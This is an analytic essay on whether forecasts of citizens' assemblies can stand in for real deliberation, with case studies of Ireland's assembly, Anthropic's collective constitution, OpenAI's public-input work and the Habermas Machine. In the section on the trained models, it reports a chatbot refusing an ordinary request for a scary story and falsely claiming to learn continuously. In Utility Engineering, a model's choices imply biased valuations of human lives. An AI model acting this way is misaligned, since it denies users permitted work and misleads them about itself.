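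Laffoy told the committee that the legitimacy of the recommendations was "built upon the robust process". She listed the hours, the witnesses and the care taken over the ballots, but did not claim that the assembly had found the correct answer. She also insisted that the assembly had only made recommendations. Elected politicians would decide what to do with them, and under the Irish constitution the people would make the final decision.

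A forecast involves none of this procedure. If pollsters could name the winner of an election the day before with 99 per cent confidence, no democracy would cancel the vote and install the predicted winner, although doing so would save money and almost never change who governed. People vote to exercise power over who rules them, and a prediction of their votes doesn't exercise it for them. In the same way, a forecast of how 99 Irish people would vote on abortion gives none of them a say, or a chance to call an extra witness or object to a ballot paper.

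Real panels have less of an advantage over forecasts in letting people question the verdict and hold someone to account, because they do only moderately well at either. In Ireland the ballots were secret, and the Assembly's rules, given in *About the 2016–2018 Citizens' Assembly*, barred members from giving interviews while they were considering a topic. Members did not have to defend their votes, and voters could not remove them from the Assembly. Outsiders could still watch the plenary sessions, read all the papers and question the chair.

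A predictor could also publish its evidence and explain its number, but the explanation would be of a different kind from a panel member's. If the forecast is that the panel will probably approve of abortion up to 12 weeks, the explanation might be that younger members start out in favour and that personal testimony tends to move the undecided. These may be excellent reasons to expect approval, but they have no bearing on whether abortion up to 12 weeks should be allowed. A panel member explaining a vote to approve would talk about women and foetuses.

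Parliament might try to restore the missing authority by passing a law that lets a regulator rely on forecasts for minor decisions, provided that anyone affected can demand a real panel. Decisions under such a law could be legitimate, as a planning officer's decisions are, but their legitimacy would come from parliament and the right of appeal. Parliament could delegate the same decisions to a civil servant with no forecast, so the case for using the forecast would still depend on its value as evidence.

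### Why should anyone defer to a panel?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont argues that even a real panel has no authority over people who were not on it. A random sample resembles the public before it deliberates, but by the end its members have read and heard things the public hasn't, and their opinions may differ from the public's. If the panel still agrees with the majority outside, its verdict changes nothing. If it disagrees, the majority is expected to accept a conclusion without having considered the reasons for it, which Lafont calls blind deference.

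The objection is especially strong for people on the losing side. In the Irish assembly, 12 members still wanted to keep the article in full after five weekends. Someone at home who agreed with them could not tell whether the same programme would have changed her mind. The 79 votes on the other side are some evidence of how people in general respond to the arguments, but much weaker evidence of how she would respond, given her own convictions about when life begins. To follow the panel, she would have to set those convictions aside and defer to strangers whose values she may not share.

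Lafont does think panels are useful for challenging a majority opinion or warning the public of an issue it has neglected. In both cases the panel gives other people something to argue about, and they still decide for themselves. Many Irish voters in 2024 could not have deferred to the assembly on gender equality, because only 47 per cent of the people Ipsos B&A interviewed knew it had taken place.

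Fishkin accepts that the rest of the public has not deliberated, but replies that the verdict is only a recommendation. Officials are going to act on some picture of public opinion, and the usual alternative is a poll of people who have barely thought about the question. It seems reasonable, then, to give some weight to what a random sample concluded under good conditions, and to publish its reasons so that others can assess them. This is a good answer for an official choosing between two sources of advice, but a weaker one for the woman who wanted to keep the article, since she already has a view and isn't looking for advice.

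Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends more ambitious panels in *Open Democracy* (2020), including some that would make laws. She points out that citizens already live under laws made by legislators whose reasoning they never followed, so if deference to a panel is blind, much of the deference that representative government requires is blind too. A lottery also treats people more equally than an election because everyone has the same chance of a seat, whereas elections favour the rich, the confident and the well connected. She would keep panels open to outsiders through petitions, public submissions and referendums.

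The comparison with parliament is fair, but voters can remove their legislators at the next election, and Lafont would reply that they lack this control over a panel. Landemore's openness is meant to supply some of it. Neither side of this dispute offers much support to a forecast, because an assembly that is only forecast has no seats that people could have an equal chance of filling and no members they could petition. Fishkin's modest claim that the verdict is useful advice about what people would conclude still applies, but the forecaster's errors make that advice less useful.

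A forecast also makes Lafont's objection harder to answer. The woman at home could at least have read the assembly's papers and watched its members struggle with her doubts. With a forecast, she would have to trust that the panel would reason well and that the machine's prediction of its conclusion was correct.

### Judgments for which nobody answers

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that produced moral judgments on short descriptions of actions. It labelled "killing a bear to please your child" as bad and killing one to save the child as acceptable. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, call any such system unsafe "at any accuracy", and several of their reasons are relevant to forecasts of panels.

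Delphi's makers described it as a model of people's moral views that took no position on whether those views were correct. Talat and colleagues reply that a system which answers "it's wrong" is passing judgment, however its makers describe it. Delphi's training data came from paid online workers, who were overwhelmingly white and American in the datasets that recorded this, so at best the model could reproduce what those people thought at that time. Averaging guesses of an ox's weight works because the ox has a weight that can be checked, but there is no such check for moral opinions. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which is a majority view in parts of Europe.

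They also hold that a society's morality develops through dissent, as it did over slavery and homosexuality. A machine that issues the average judgment leaves no room for dissenters to argue back. They call this "populism without democracy", since it appeals to a majority that never took part. Finally, nobody is accountable for the output. The workers have lost control of what the model does with their opinions, its makers can present it as the voice of the people, and nobody can hold the model itself responsible.

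A forecast of a panel's verdict avoids some of this because it is not itself a moral judgment. A dissenter can accept that "a panel of 200 Canadians has a 35 per cent chance of approving" and still say that the panel would be mistaken. The panelists would also have studied the subject and heard opposing arguments, unlike the workers who labelled Delphi's data.

These advantages disappear once a system acts on the forecast automatically. If software blocks every action that a panel would probably reject, the forecast becomes a verdict on the person whose action is blocked, and it makes little difference to her that it only predicted how 200 Canadians would vote. Prejudice also remains a problem. A panel in a country where most people dislike the Roma might vote against them, and an accurate predictor would forecast that vote. Roma witnesses might change some minds on a real panel, but a predictor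 trained on the records of earlier panels could miss such a change until enough panels had voted differently.

Talat and colleagues rest part of their case on the claim that language models imitate text without understanding it. That claim is more contentious than the rest of their case, and the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on it. Even a machine that understood the issue perfectly could not be removed from office or made to pay damages. The remedy is to make a named person responsible for each decision and require them to give their own reasons, rather than just report that the forecast was 0.9.

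### How much evidence is lost on the way

Assume for now that a value question has a right yes-or-no answer. Suppose a panel gets such questions right 80 per cent of the time, and the forecast of the panel's verdict is correct 85 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so the forecaster is equally likely to miss the verdict whether the panel is right or wrong.

The forecast can be right in two ways. It can match a panel that is right, which happens in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 per cent of cases. It can also miss the verdict of a panel that is wrong, and land on the right answer by accident, in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 per cent of cases. Altogether it is right 71 per cent of the time. If r is the panel's accuracy and m is the rate at which the forecast matches it, then

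P(forecast is right) = rm + (1 − r)(1 − m).

The same relation is easier to use in another form. Call the amount by which twice a probability exceeds one its edge over a coin toss, so that 80 per cent has an edge of 0.6 and 85 per cent has an edge of 0.7. The edges multiply:

2P − 1 = (2r − 1)(2m − 1).

Here the combined edge is 0.42, which corresponds to being right 71 per cent of the time. A panel that was right only 60 per cent of the time would have an edge of 0.2, and the same forecaster would reduce that to 0.14, or 57 per cent accuracy. As long as the errors are independent, better forecasting cannot raise the combined edge above r, the panel's own edge.

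A forecast that points to the right answer 71 per cent of the time may still be less useful than the alternatives. If an ordinary opinion poll would do so 72 per cent of the time, it is a better guide than the forecast of a panel, even though the panel itself is better than the poll.

The forecast's misses are also unlikely to be independent of the panel's errors. If every miss fell on a question where the panel was wrong, the forecast would be right 95 per cent of the time, and if every miss fell where the panel was right, 65 per cent. Both kinds of error are probably concentrated on the hard questions. Suppose that on the easier half of the questions the panel is right 95 per cent of the time and the forecast matches it 98 per cent of the time, while on the harder half the figures are 65 and 72 per cent. The averages are still 80 and 85 per cent, but the forecast is right about 75 per cent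 of the time overall. On the harder half, where people most want help, it is right only 57 per cent of the time.

The panel's own errors weaken a stated probability in the same way. If a forecast puts the chance of a yes from the panel at 90 per cent, and the panel's yes and no are each right 80 per cent of the time, the chance that yes is the right answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent. An official who took the 90 per cent as the chance that the policy is right would overestimate that chance by 16 percentage points.

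### What "right" would have to mean

An audit can measure the 85 per cent, but it could measure the 80 per cent only if someone already knew the correct answers.

The number is easiest to understand if "right" means agreeing with what the whole public would conclude after going through the same programme. A panel could then be wrong because of who happened to be drawn, and running enough panels would show how often that happens. But this is a fairly weak standard, because if the briefing misled every panel in the same way, it would mislead the whole public too, and the panels would still count as right.

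Someone who believes that moral truths are independent of anyone's opinion wants more than this, but has no answer key to check a verdict against. Voting theory doesn't provide one. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority of them is more reliable than any single voter. With 91 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 83 per cent of the time. If each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 17 per cent of the time. The theorem can't be used to determine whether the members of an assembly on abortion are more likely to be right than wrong.

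In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore gives a different reason to trust groups, which is that people with varied backgrounds make different mistakes and notice different things, so together they often do better than a few similar experts. This is plausible for questions whose answers people can recognise once somebody proposes them, but less clear for a question like abortion, where opponents can fully understand each other's arguments and still disagree.

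Endorsement by later generations doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right. Irish voters approved the abortion article by 66.9 per cent in 1983 and removed it by 66.4 per cent in 2018. By the standard of 2018 the earlier vote was a mistake, and most people who welcomed the change would say so. But the later majority isn't necessarily wiser, and voters in 2053 may not agree with it. Ideal reflection can't supply numbers either, because nobody can observe its verdicts.

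Some people deny that value questions have right answers. For them r doesn't exist, because there is nothing for the panel to be right about. They could still respect the Irish assembly as a fair way of settling a dispute, but a forecast lacks that procedural authority. They would learn from a forecast only what a certain group would probably say. This may be useful to a politician who wants to know which compromise would hold, but it cannot stand in for an answer to a value question.

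Without a measured r, an honest user of forecasts would have to say what value they are assuming and show how the conclusion changes with it. The forecast in the example is a fair guide if r is 80 per cent and worthless if r is 50 per cent. Below 50 per cent, the opposite of the forecast would be a better guide than the forecast itself.

### People with no seat

If a panel's accuracy includes fairness to everyone a decision affects, it also depends on who is missing from the panel. The Irish assembly acknowledged that emigrants and people under 18 had no direct representation among its members. Neither did foreigners living in Ireland, although the abortion law applied to them, because Parliament had limited membership to citizens entitled to vote in a referendum. Savita Halappanavar's death in 2012, after a Galway hospital refused her an abortion, did much to revive the campaign against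 the article. As an Indian citizen, she could not have been a member of the assembly.

Organisers can correct some omissions in an assembly's membership. In British Columbia, the lottery selected no one from the province's First Nations, so the government changed the rules to let two Indigenous members join. Two people among 160 have little effect on a vote, but they can point out what the other members have overlooked.

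Other absences are permanent. The Irish assembly went on to discuss climate change, which will mostly affect people who live elsewhere or have not been born. Animals can't attend a panel on factory farming. Members may care about all of them, and someone can speak for them, as in the Japanese town of Yahaba, where researchers asked some residents to argue as though they were living in 2060. But a proxy can only guess what the absent would say, and has less to lose than they do if the panel ignores their interests.

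People also disagree about whether the assembly left anyone out. Someone who believes that a foetus has the same moral standing as its mother will think the assembly excluded the group whose lives it was discussing. Organisers cannot choose a neutral membership for a panel on abortion, because deciding who ought to have a voice requires answering part of the question the panel was set.

Convening more panels doesn't reduce this kind of error. If Irish adults give too little weight to people in Bangladesh when they discuss emissions, a thousand Irish panels will share that bias, and a perfect predictor will reproduce it. Forecasting helps here because asking what a panel of Bangladeshis would conclude about Irish emissions is no harder than asking about a panel in Dublin, and an auditor could convene a few panels in Bangladesh to check. An auditor couldn't check forecasts about panels of people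 born in 2150, or of animals such as hens, because nobody could convene those panels.

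## Anthropic's collective constitution

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which looks for ways to give the public a say over new technology, asked roughly a thousand Americans to choose rules for a chatbot. They turned the answers into a constitution and trained a language model on it. The constitution is harder to forecast than a vote on two reactors, because it has 75 principles and the organisers shaped much of the wording.

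Anthropic was already training its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. For each prompt, a grader model compares two possible replies and picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". These picks guide the training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, says one advantage of this method is that outsiders can read the principles and argue about them, which they can't do with the scattered choices of paid raters. But Anthropic's own staff had written the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the post announcing its new project, Anthropic concedes that developers have an outsized role in selecting a model's values.

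### Votes without discussion

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the United States by age, gender, income and region. The company's records did not allow matching by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with family or friends, because unscreened participants in the pilots often submitted nonsense. They expected this to introduce little bias, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product have never discussed it with family or friends. Anthropic calls the sample only "roughly representative" in its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

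Participants voted on Polis, an open-source website where people respond to one another's short statements. They clicked "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each statement they saw, and after 30 votes they could add statements. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. Each remaining statement received about 140 votes on average, or fewer if some votes went to statements that the moderators later removed.

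Governments and towns had used Polis for years before this. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, when national politics had deeply divided the town. About 2,000 of its 65,000 residents took part, and they still agreed on several local issues, including traffic and internet access. The paper places Polis between an ordinary poll and a citizens' assembly, since it is faster and cheaper than an assembly but less robust.

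Participants in Anthropic's exercise did not deliberate as a panel does, although Anthropic calls it an "online deliberation process" and CIP presents it as one of its "Alignment Assemblies". They received no balanced briefing, questioned no experts and never talked to one another. Each voted alone, on fewer than 40 statements on average. They voted only once, so nobody knows how discussion would have changed their opinions. The exercise was closest to the first survey of a deliberative poll, except that the respondents wrote many of the questions. Huang and colleagues suggest adding deliberation. This is feasible, since the Meta-sponsored forum used in DeliberationBench was a deliberative poll about chatbots.

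### Agreement across opinion groups

Polis uses the votes to place participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and then divides the map into opinion groups. Here it found two, containing roughly two-thirds and one-third of the participants. Huang and colleagues scored each statement s by its group-aware consensus,

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s),

which multiplies together, for every group g, the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees. They kept statements that scored about 0.723 or more.

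If 86 per cent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74 and goes into the constitution. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree, overall support is still about 86 per cent, but the statement scores only 0.67 and is left out. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree". The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. With three groups, 86 per cent agreement in each would give only 0.64.

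*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula prevents the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one, but it protects only minorities that appear as a group on the map. If 5 per cent of each group rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.90. People with a rare disability could be in that position on a rule that matters mainly to them.

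Most of the 75 principles are uncontroversial, such as that replies should be honest, respectful and easy to understand, and should not be abusive or encourage self-harm. Two statements that divided the groups failed. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have had it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. So a consensus filter leaves out the value questions on which people most need an answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they let the model decide what to do when principles conflict.

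### The organisers' choices

Anthropic published a long list of its judgment calls, so readers can see how much a forecaster would have needed to know besides public opinion.

| Choice | What the organisers did | Why a forecast must fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Admitted US adults already familiar with generative AI | People new to chatbots might want different rules |
| Seed statements | Wrote 21 examples to start the voting | Examples influence what people propose, and can win votes themselves |
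| Moderation | CIP removed or rewrote statements under criteria set in advance | Nobody can vote on a statement that a moderator has deleted |
| Agreement measure | Multiplied agreement across two groups | A simple majority count would admit different statements |
| Threshold | Took the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas | A longer list lowers the bar for every statement |
| Duplicates | Merged similar statements by hand | Merging decides how much weight an idea gets in training |
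| Rewording | Turned each statement into an instruction for the grader | The grader applies the final wording, on which nobody voted |

The organisers chose the threshold to produce about 95 ideas, the number they counted in Anthropic's own constitution, because they knew their training method worked on a text of about that size. They did not base it on how much support participants thought was enough. They could instead have matched the constitution's 58 principles, or kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training. The median statement scored 0.70, just under the cut-off, so a slightly lower cut-off could have let in many more statements.

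The same moderation criteria can also give different results at different times. CIP rejected the proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot had no way to do so. Some AI agents can now send emails, so a moderator applying the same criterion today might let people vote on the proposal.

The organisers were least sure about merging similar statements. They combined a statement against saying racist or sexist things with one against encouraging racism and another against discriminating on race or sexual preference. This stopped an idea from counting three times just because three people had submitted it independently. But Anthropic admits that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and that it may have made the wrong trade-off.

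Comparing the lists suggests that the seed statements made a material difference to the finished constitution, although Huang and colleagues think this unlikely because participants soon added many more. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in it almost word for word, either alone or merged with similar statements. Anthropic cites a principle on "freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination" as an example of the public's constitution resembling its own, but that principle is a seed the organisers had adapted from Anthropic's constitution. The organisers present the two failed statements about the common good and individual liberty as examples of conflicting public statements, but these were also seeds.

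Nine of the 21 seeds passed, which is close to the rate for all statements, so the seeds had no obvious advantage in the voting. Participants did endorse those nine, but endorsing a rule someone else wrote is weaker evidence of an independent view than proposing it. Huang and colleagues found that the two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. That figure therefore overstates how far the public and the company reached the same ideas separately.

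The other half of the public's list has more on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it describes good behaviour more often than it forbids bad behaviour. Anthropic's list has several principles about not offending non-Western audiences and others against seeming to give medical, legal or financial advice. The public's list has no close match for these. A few of the public's principles would have been hard to foresee, such as one that favours the reply with "the least jealousy towards humans".

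### How the trained model behaved

To test the effect of the new constitution, Anthropic trained two small models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the principles.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

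The last two rows are Elo ratings, which Huang and colleagues calculated from people's choices between pairs of models. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues treat this gap as only just significant, while Anthropic reported no significant difference in an earlier post.

The public's model did better on BBQ, a test of social bias that measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. It was less biased in all nine categories. The difference was especially large on disability, perhaps because of the principles on accessibility. The overall difference, which Anthropic calls "clear but small", comes from one training run for each constitution. Rewording a few principles without changing their meaning might also have changed the scores, and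 without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the public's values.

On opinion survey questions, the public's model gave answers that were two to three points less like Americans' answers, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this model declined to give an opinion more often because its constitution stresses impartiality. If so, a model can do what people want from a chatbot while answering less like them. Predicting the public's rules for an AI is therefore a different task from predicting the public's opinions.

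None of these tests measured how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far such models follow specific principles. Huang and colleagues give some suggestive examples. The public's model declined to write a scary story about death, and its constitution includes a principle that favours the least scary reply. Someone who agrees that an AI shouldn't be scary may still want it to write ghost stories. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model claimed to be learning and improving continuously. The other model replied, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its training and did not change. The public model's answer fits a principle about learning from mistakes but conflicts with its constitution's many principles about truthfulness. Huang and colleagues suggest that examples of a model's behaviour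 would have helped participants connect a principle with its consequences.

### Forecasting votes and forecasting a text

A predictor could have forecast the votes on each statement. For example, it would receive the statement "The AI should be obedient to the user" and a description of the sample and the rules, then give a probability that the statement would reach the cut-off. The vote count would show whether it did, and the Brier score would measure the forecast's accuracy.

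Asking whether most people would agree with a statement would be too easy. Most statements were popular, and the median gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was about 75 percentage points, so a forecaster could have done well by always answering yes. Asking whether a statement would reach the cut-off is a better test of skill, because fewer than half did.

The sampling error is still quite large. If a statement's 140 votes split between the groups in proportion to their size, about 90 came from the larger group and 50 from the smaller. The standard error of a score near the cut-off is then about 0.05. A statement that would score 0.75 if the whole population voted would miss the cut-off in about three samples out of ten. For that statement, the noise ceiling is a Brier score of 0.21, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

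If the predictor has to write out its predicted constitution, someone must decide beforehand when two texts count as the same. Requiring an exact match would be unreasonable, because the published text contains misspellings such as "provies" and "uers".

One possible rule is the method that Huang and colleagues used to compare the two constitutions. They labelled each principle with a word or two, such as "objectivity", and counted the labels that both lists shared. The matching requires judgment. For example, they had to decide whether a principle against sexual harassment matched one against harassing replies in general, and concluded that it narrowly did. The rule also needs a baseline. Anthropic's constitution, which existed before anyone voted, would score about 50 per cent as a forecast of the public's, so a predictor would have to score higher than that to improve on it.

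The rule must also penalise long forecasts. A forecast of 300 principles might cover 70 of the public's 75, but the other 230 would match nothing. Missing the principle about threats to humanity is surely worse than missing the one about being "more convenient", but any set of weights for the principles expresses somebody's values.

An auditor could instead train one model on the forecast text and another on the real one, and compare how they behave. The prompts would have to be ones where the two texts lead to different replies. Anthropic's two models scored about the same on knowledge and mathematics tests, although their constitutions shared only about half their concepts. The models differed clearly when Huang and colleagues chose prompts likely to reveal differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution answered that the landing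 was real, while the other answered that it had no view.

A simpler method is to turn the text back into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the constitution will include a principle about people with disabilities. Two judges who haven't seen the forecasts can decide the answers, and the Brier score applies again. But someone has to think of the questions, and few people would have asked in advance about jealousy towards humans. An auditor could avoid this problem by writing the questions after the vote, including some about topics the public left out, and putting them to a predictor whose knowledge ends before the vote.

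### Judging replies instead of rules

OpenAI's main public-input exercise avoided some of these problems by asking people about particular replies. For *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies using the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

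People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the model had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have matched people's tastes for reasons unrelated to the Spec. The 80 per cent figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other.

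A ranking of replies is easier to forecast than a constitution, and nobody has to guess what "least scary" would mean in practice. But OpenAI still had to turn rankings into rules. In one approach, a reasoning model looked for disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher sometimes noticed what the automated method missed, including in a conversation with indirect signs of suicidal intent.

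OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. Changes to the highest-ranking rules were the least likely to be adopted. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant. Someone forecasting the new Spec would have to predict the reviewers' decisions as well as the public's views. The participants did not deliberate here either. They judged each reply separately, so someone could favour allowing erotica without weighing it against children's safety.

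OpenAI has also released CoVal, a dataset that pairs sensitive prompts with criteria that participants wrote for judging the replies. Researchers can use these criteria to see which values people are trading off when they disagree, such as caution against helpfulness. Forecasters can learn more from the criteria than from the rankings alone, because two people may choose the same reply for different reasons and then disagree on the next prompt.

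The choice of replies can bias such a study just as seed statements can. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all, and found that people's preferences vary far more than the replies of current language models. If all the replies are similar, participants can't show that they wanted something else. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a way to generate more varied replies and used it to collect 233,319 comparisons, which they have made public. This is far more data than either company's exercise produced, but it records individual preferences, not what people would decide after talking to one another.

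### An assembly of simulated citizens

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that language models make fairly consistent choices between pairs of outcomes, and that some of the implied values are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for instance, implied that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christians'. The researchers proposed aligning a model's preferences with those of a "citizen assembly", which they simulated without involving the public. They cited research on real assemblies to explain why such a body would be a good standard.

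They began with 373 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a national carbon tax, and formed 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes was preferable. For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, giving age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. They then randomly assigned each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans. The language model Llama 3.3 70B played the six citizens, each of whom cast one vote. The procedure did not have the citizens read a briefing or discuss the question.

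The share of the six votes for the first outcome, p, became the target for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. On each question, the part of the training that taught it these preferences minimised

−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The expression is smallest when P(A) equals p, so the model learns to choose each outcome about as often as the simulated citizens did. On 2,550 questions kept back for testing, its agreement with their majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

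That figure measures how well one language model learned to copy another. Mazeika and colleagues report no comparison with a real assembly or even with real people's answers to the same questions. Personas failed to reproduce the Shin-Kori poll, which gives reason to doubt that the simulated answers would match real ones.

The simulated assembly has no independents, unlike the real panel in Dallas. The prompt also instructs the model not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans, which pushes both parties to the right. Mazeika and colleagues found that training on the simulated votes reduced the smaller model's political bias, but some of that change may come from this instruction.

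The high accuracy also suggests that most of the simulated votes were lopsided. If each citizen had a 60 per cent chance of choosing the more popular outcome, six of them would tie 28 per cent of the time, and the less popular outcome would win another 18 per cent. Leaving out the ties, even the best possible predictor would match the majority only about 75 per cent of the time. For accuracy to reach 90.6 per cent, the six must usually have been close to unanimous. Real people would also be close to unanimous on some pairs, such as an asteroid strike and a kayak. Near-unanimity on a carbon tax would more likely reflect the excessive uniformity that Pew found in its digital twins. Putting a few dozen of the political questions to a real panel would show which explanation is right and how accurate the predictions are for real people.

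## The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a pair of language models that helps a small group of people find a statement they can all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, which reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree. One of the models predicts how each member of the group will rank the proposed statements, and the members rank some of them a few minutes later. The members vote on the wording itself, unlike participants in Anthropic's exercise, who never voted on the final wording of their constitution.

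### A round of deliberation

Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes privately writing a short paragraph that gives a position and usually some reasons. They never meet or talk. Tessler and colleagues call this "caucus mediation", after mediators who see each party to a dispute separately.

A drafting model with 70 billion parameters takes all five opinions and generates 16 candidate statements for the group. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters then takes one person's opinion and one candidate at a time and estimates how strongly that person would agree. These estimates give a predicted ranking of the candidates for each person. A program combines the five rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule under which a statement that would beat every other one head to head always wins. The rule also prevents near-identical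 drafts from splitting the vote.

The program runs this simulated election several times and shows the winners to the group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) reports that the group sees four statements. The members rank them, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their real rankings. Each member then writes a criticism of the winner, and the two models repeat the process with the criticisms added. After ranking the revised statements, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one. All of this takes about 15 minutes.

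### Checking predictions within minutes

The researchers trained the models on data from 2,473 earlier participants. They broke people's rankings into pairs and fitted the reward model so that

P(person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a)),

where r_a and r_b are its scores for two statements, given what the person wrote. Equal scores mean a probability of one half, and a lead of one point means 73 per cent.

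These are stated probabilities about real people, so the Brier score applies to them. A ranking of four statements gives six pairwise comparisons, so five members who each rank four statements twice provide up to 60 checks in 15 minutes, though the checks are not independent. By comparison, the Shin-Kori poll took three months to provide one verdict. The reward model also has much better information than a persona simulation, because each person has just explained their view on the question.

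The main text of the paper does not report how often the reward model ranked statements correctly, so the evidence of its accuracy is indirect. The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and found that the simulated election did most to raise the group's endorsement, according to a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for an earlier version, whose statements people preferred to those of a similar model without the final ranking step. The reward model also outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that the researchers had prompted but not trained for the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so a current model might do better. The reward model's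 predictions clearly contained useful information, but these comparisons don't show whether its probabilities were calibrated.

In ordinary use, the votes also test only the predictions about drafts the group sees. If the reward model wrongly ranks a good draft last, the group never sees it, and nobody discovers the mistake. The drafts the group sees have won partly because the model overrated them, so their predicted scores will tend to be too high. The designers could measure both errors by occasionally including a losing draft, chosen at random.

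The reward model's task is also easier than forecasting a panel. It estimates whether someone who wrote a particular paragraph will like a particular statement. The hard part of predicting a deliberative poll is estimating whether people will change their minds, for instance about voting at 16, and the reward model does not estimate that.

### Mediation and agreement

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a large bonus if the group preferred theirs. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters also found them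 clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether they included the minority's view. The mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better.

Members' criticisms improved the statements. People preferred the revised version to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured a text because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran 50 more groups that compared revisions written with and without the criticisms. These groups ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher.

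Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group that splits four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Across three main experiments with 1,692 people, the average gap grew by about eight points. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

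Agreement stayed the same in 75 further groups whose members read and rated one another's paragraphs without mediation. Agreement did rise in the rounds that a human mediator won, which suggests that mediation matters more than whether a machine does it.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit, recruited to match the country's population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and considered nine questions, without expert witnesses or a fact-finding stage. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions.

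| Proposal | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong only for prisons and asylum. Opinion on Brexit did not change, and opposition to free childcare from birth grew from 33 to 41 per cent, which could be chance. A no-change forecast would have missed the new majorities on asylum and national pride. The reward model could not have predicted them either, because it estimated reactions to drafts.

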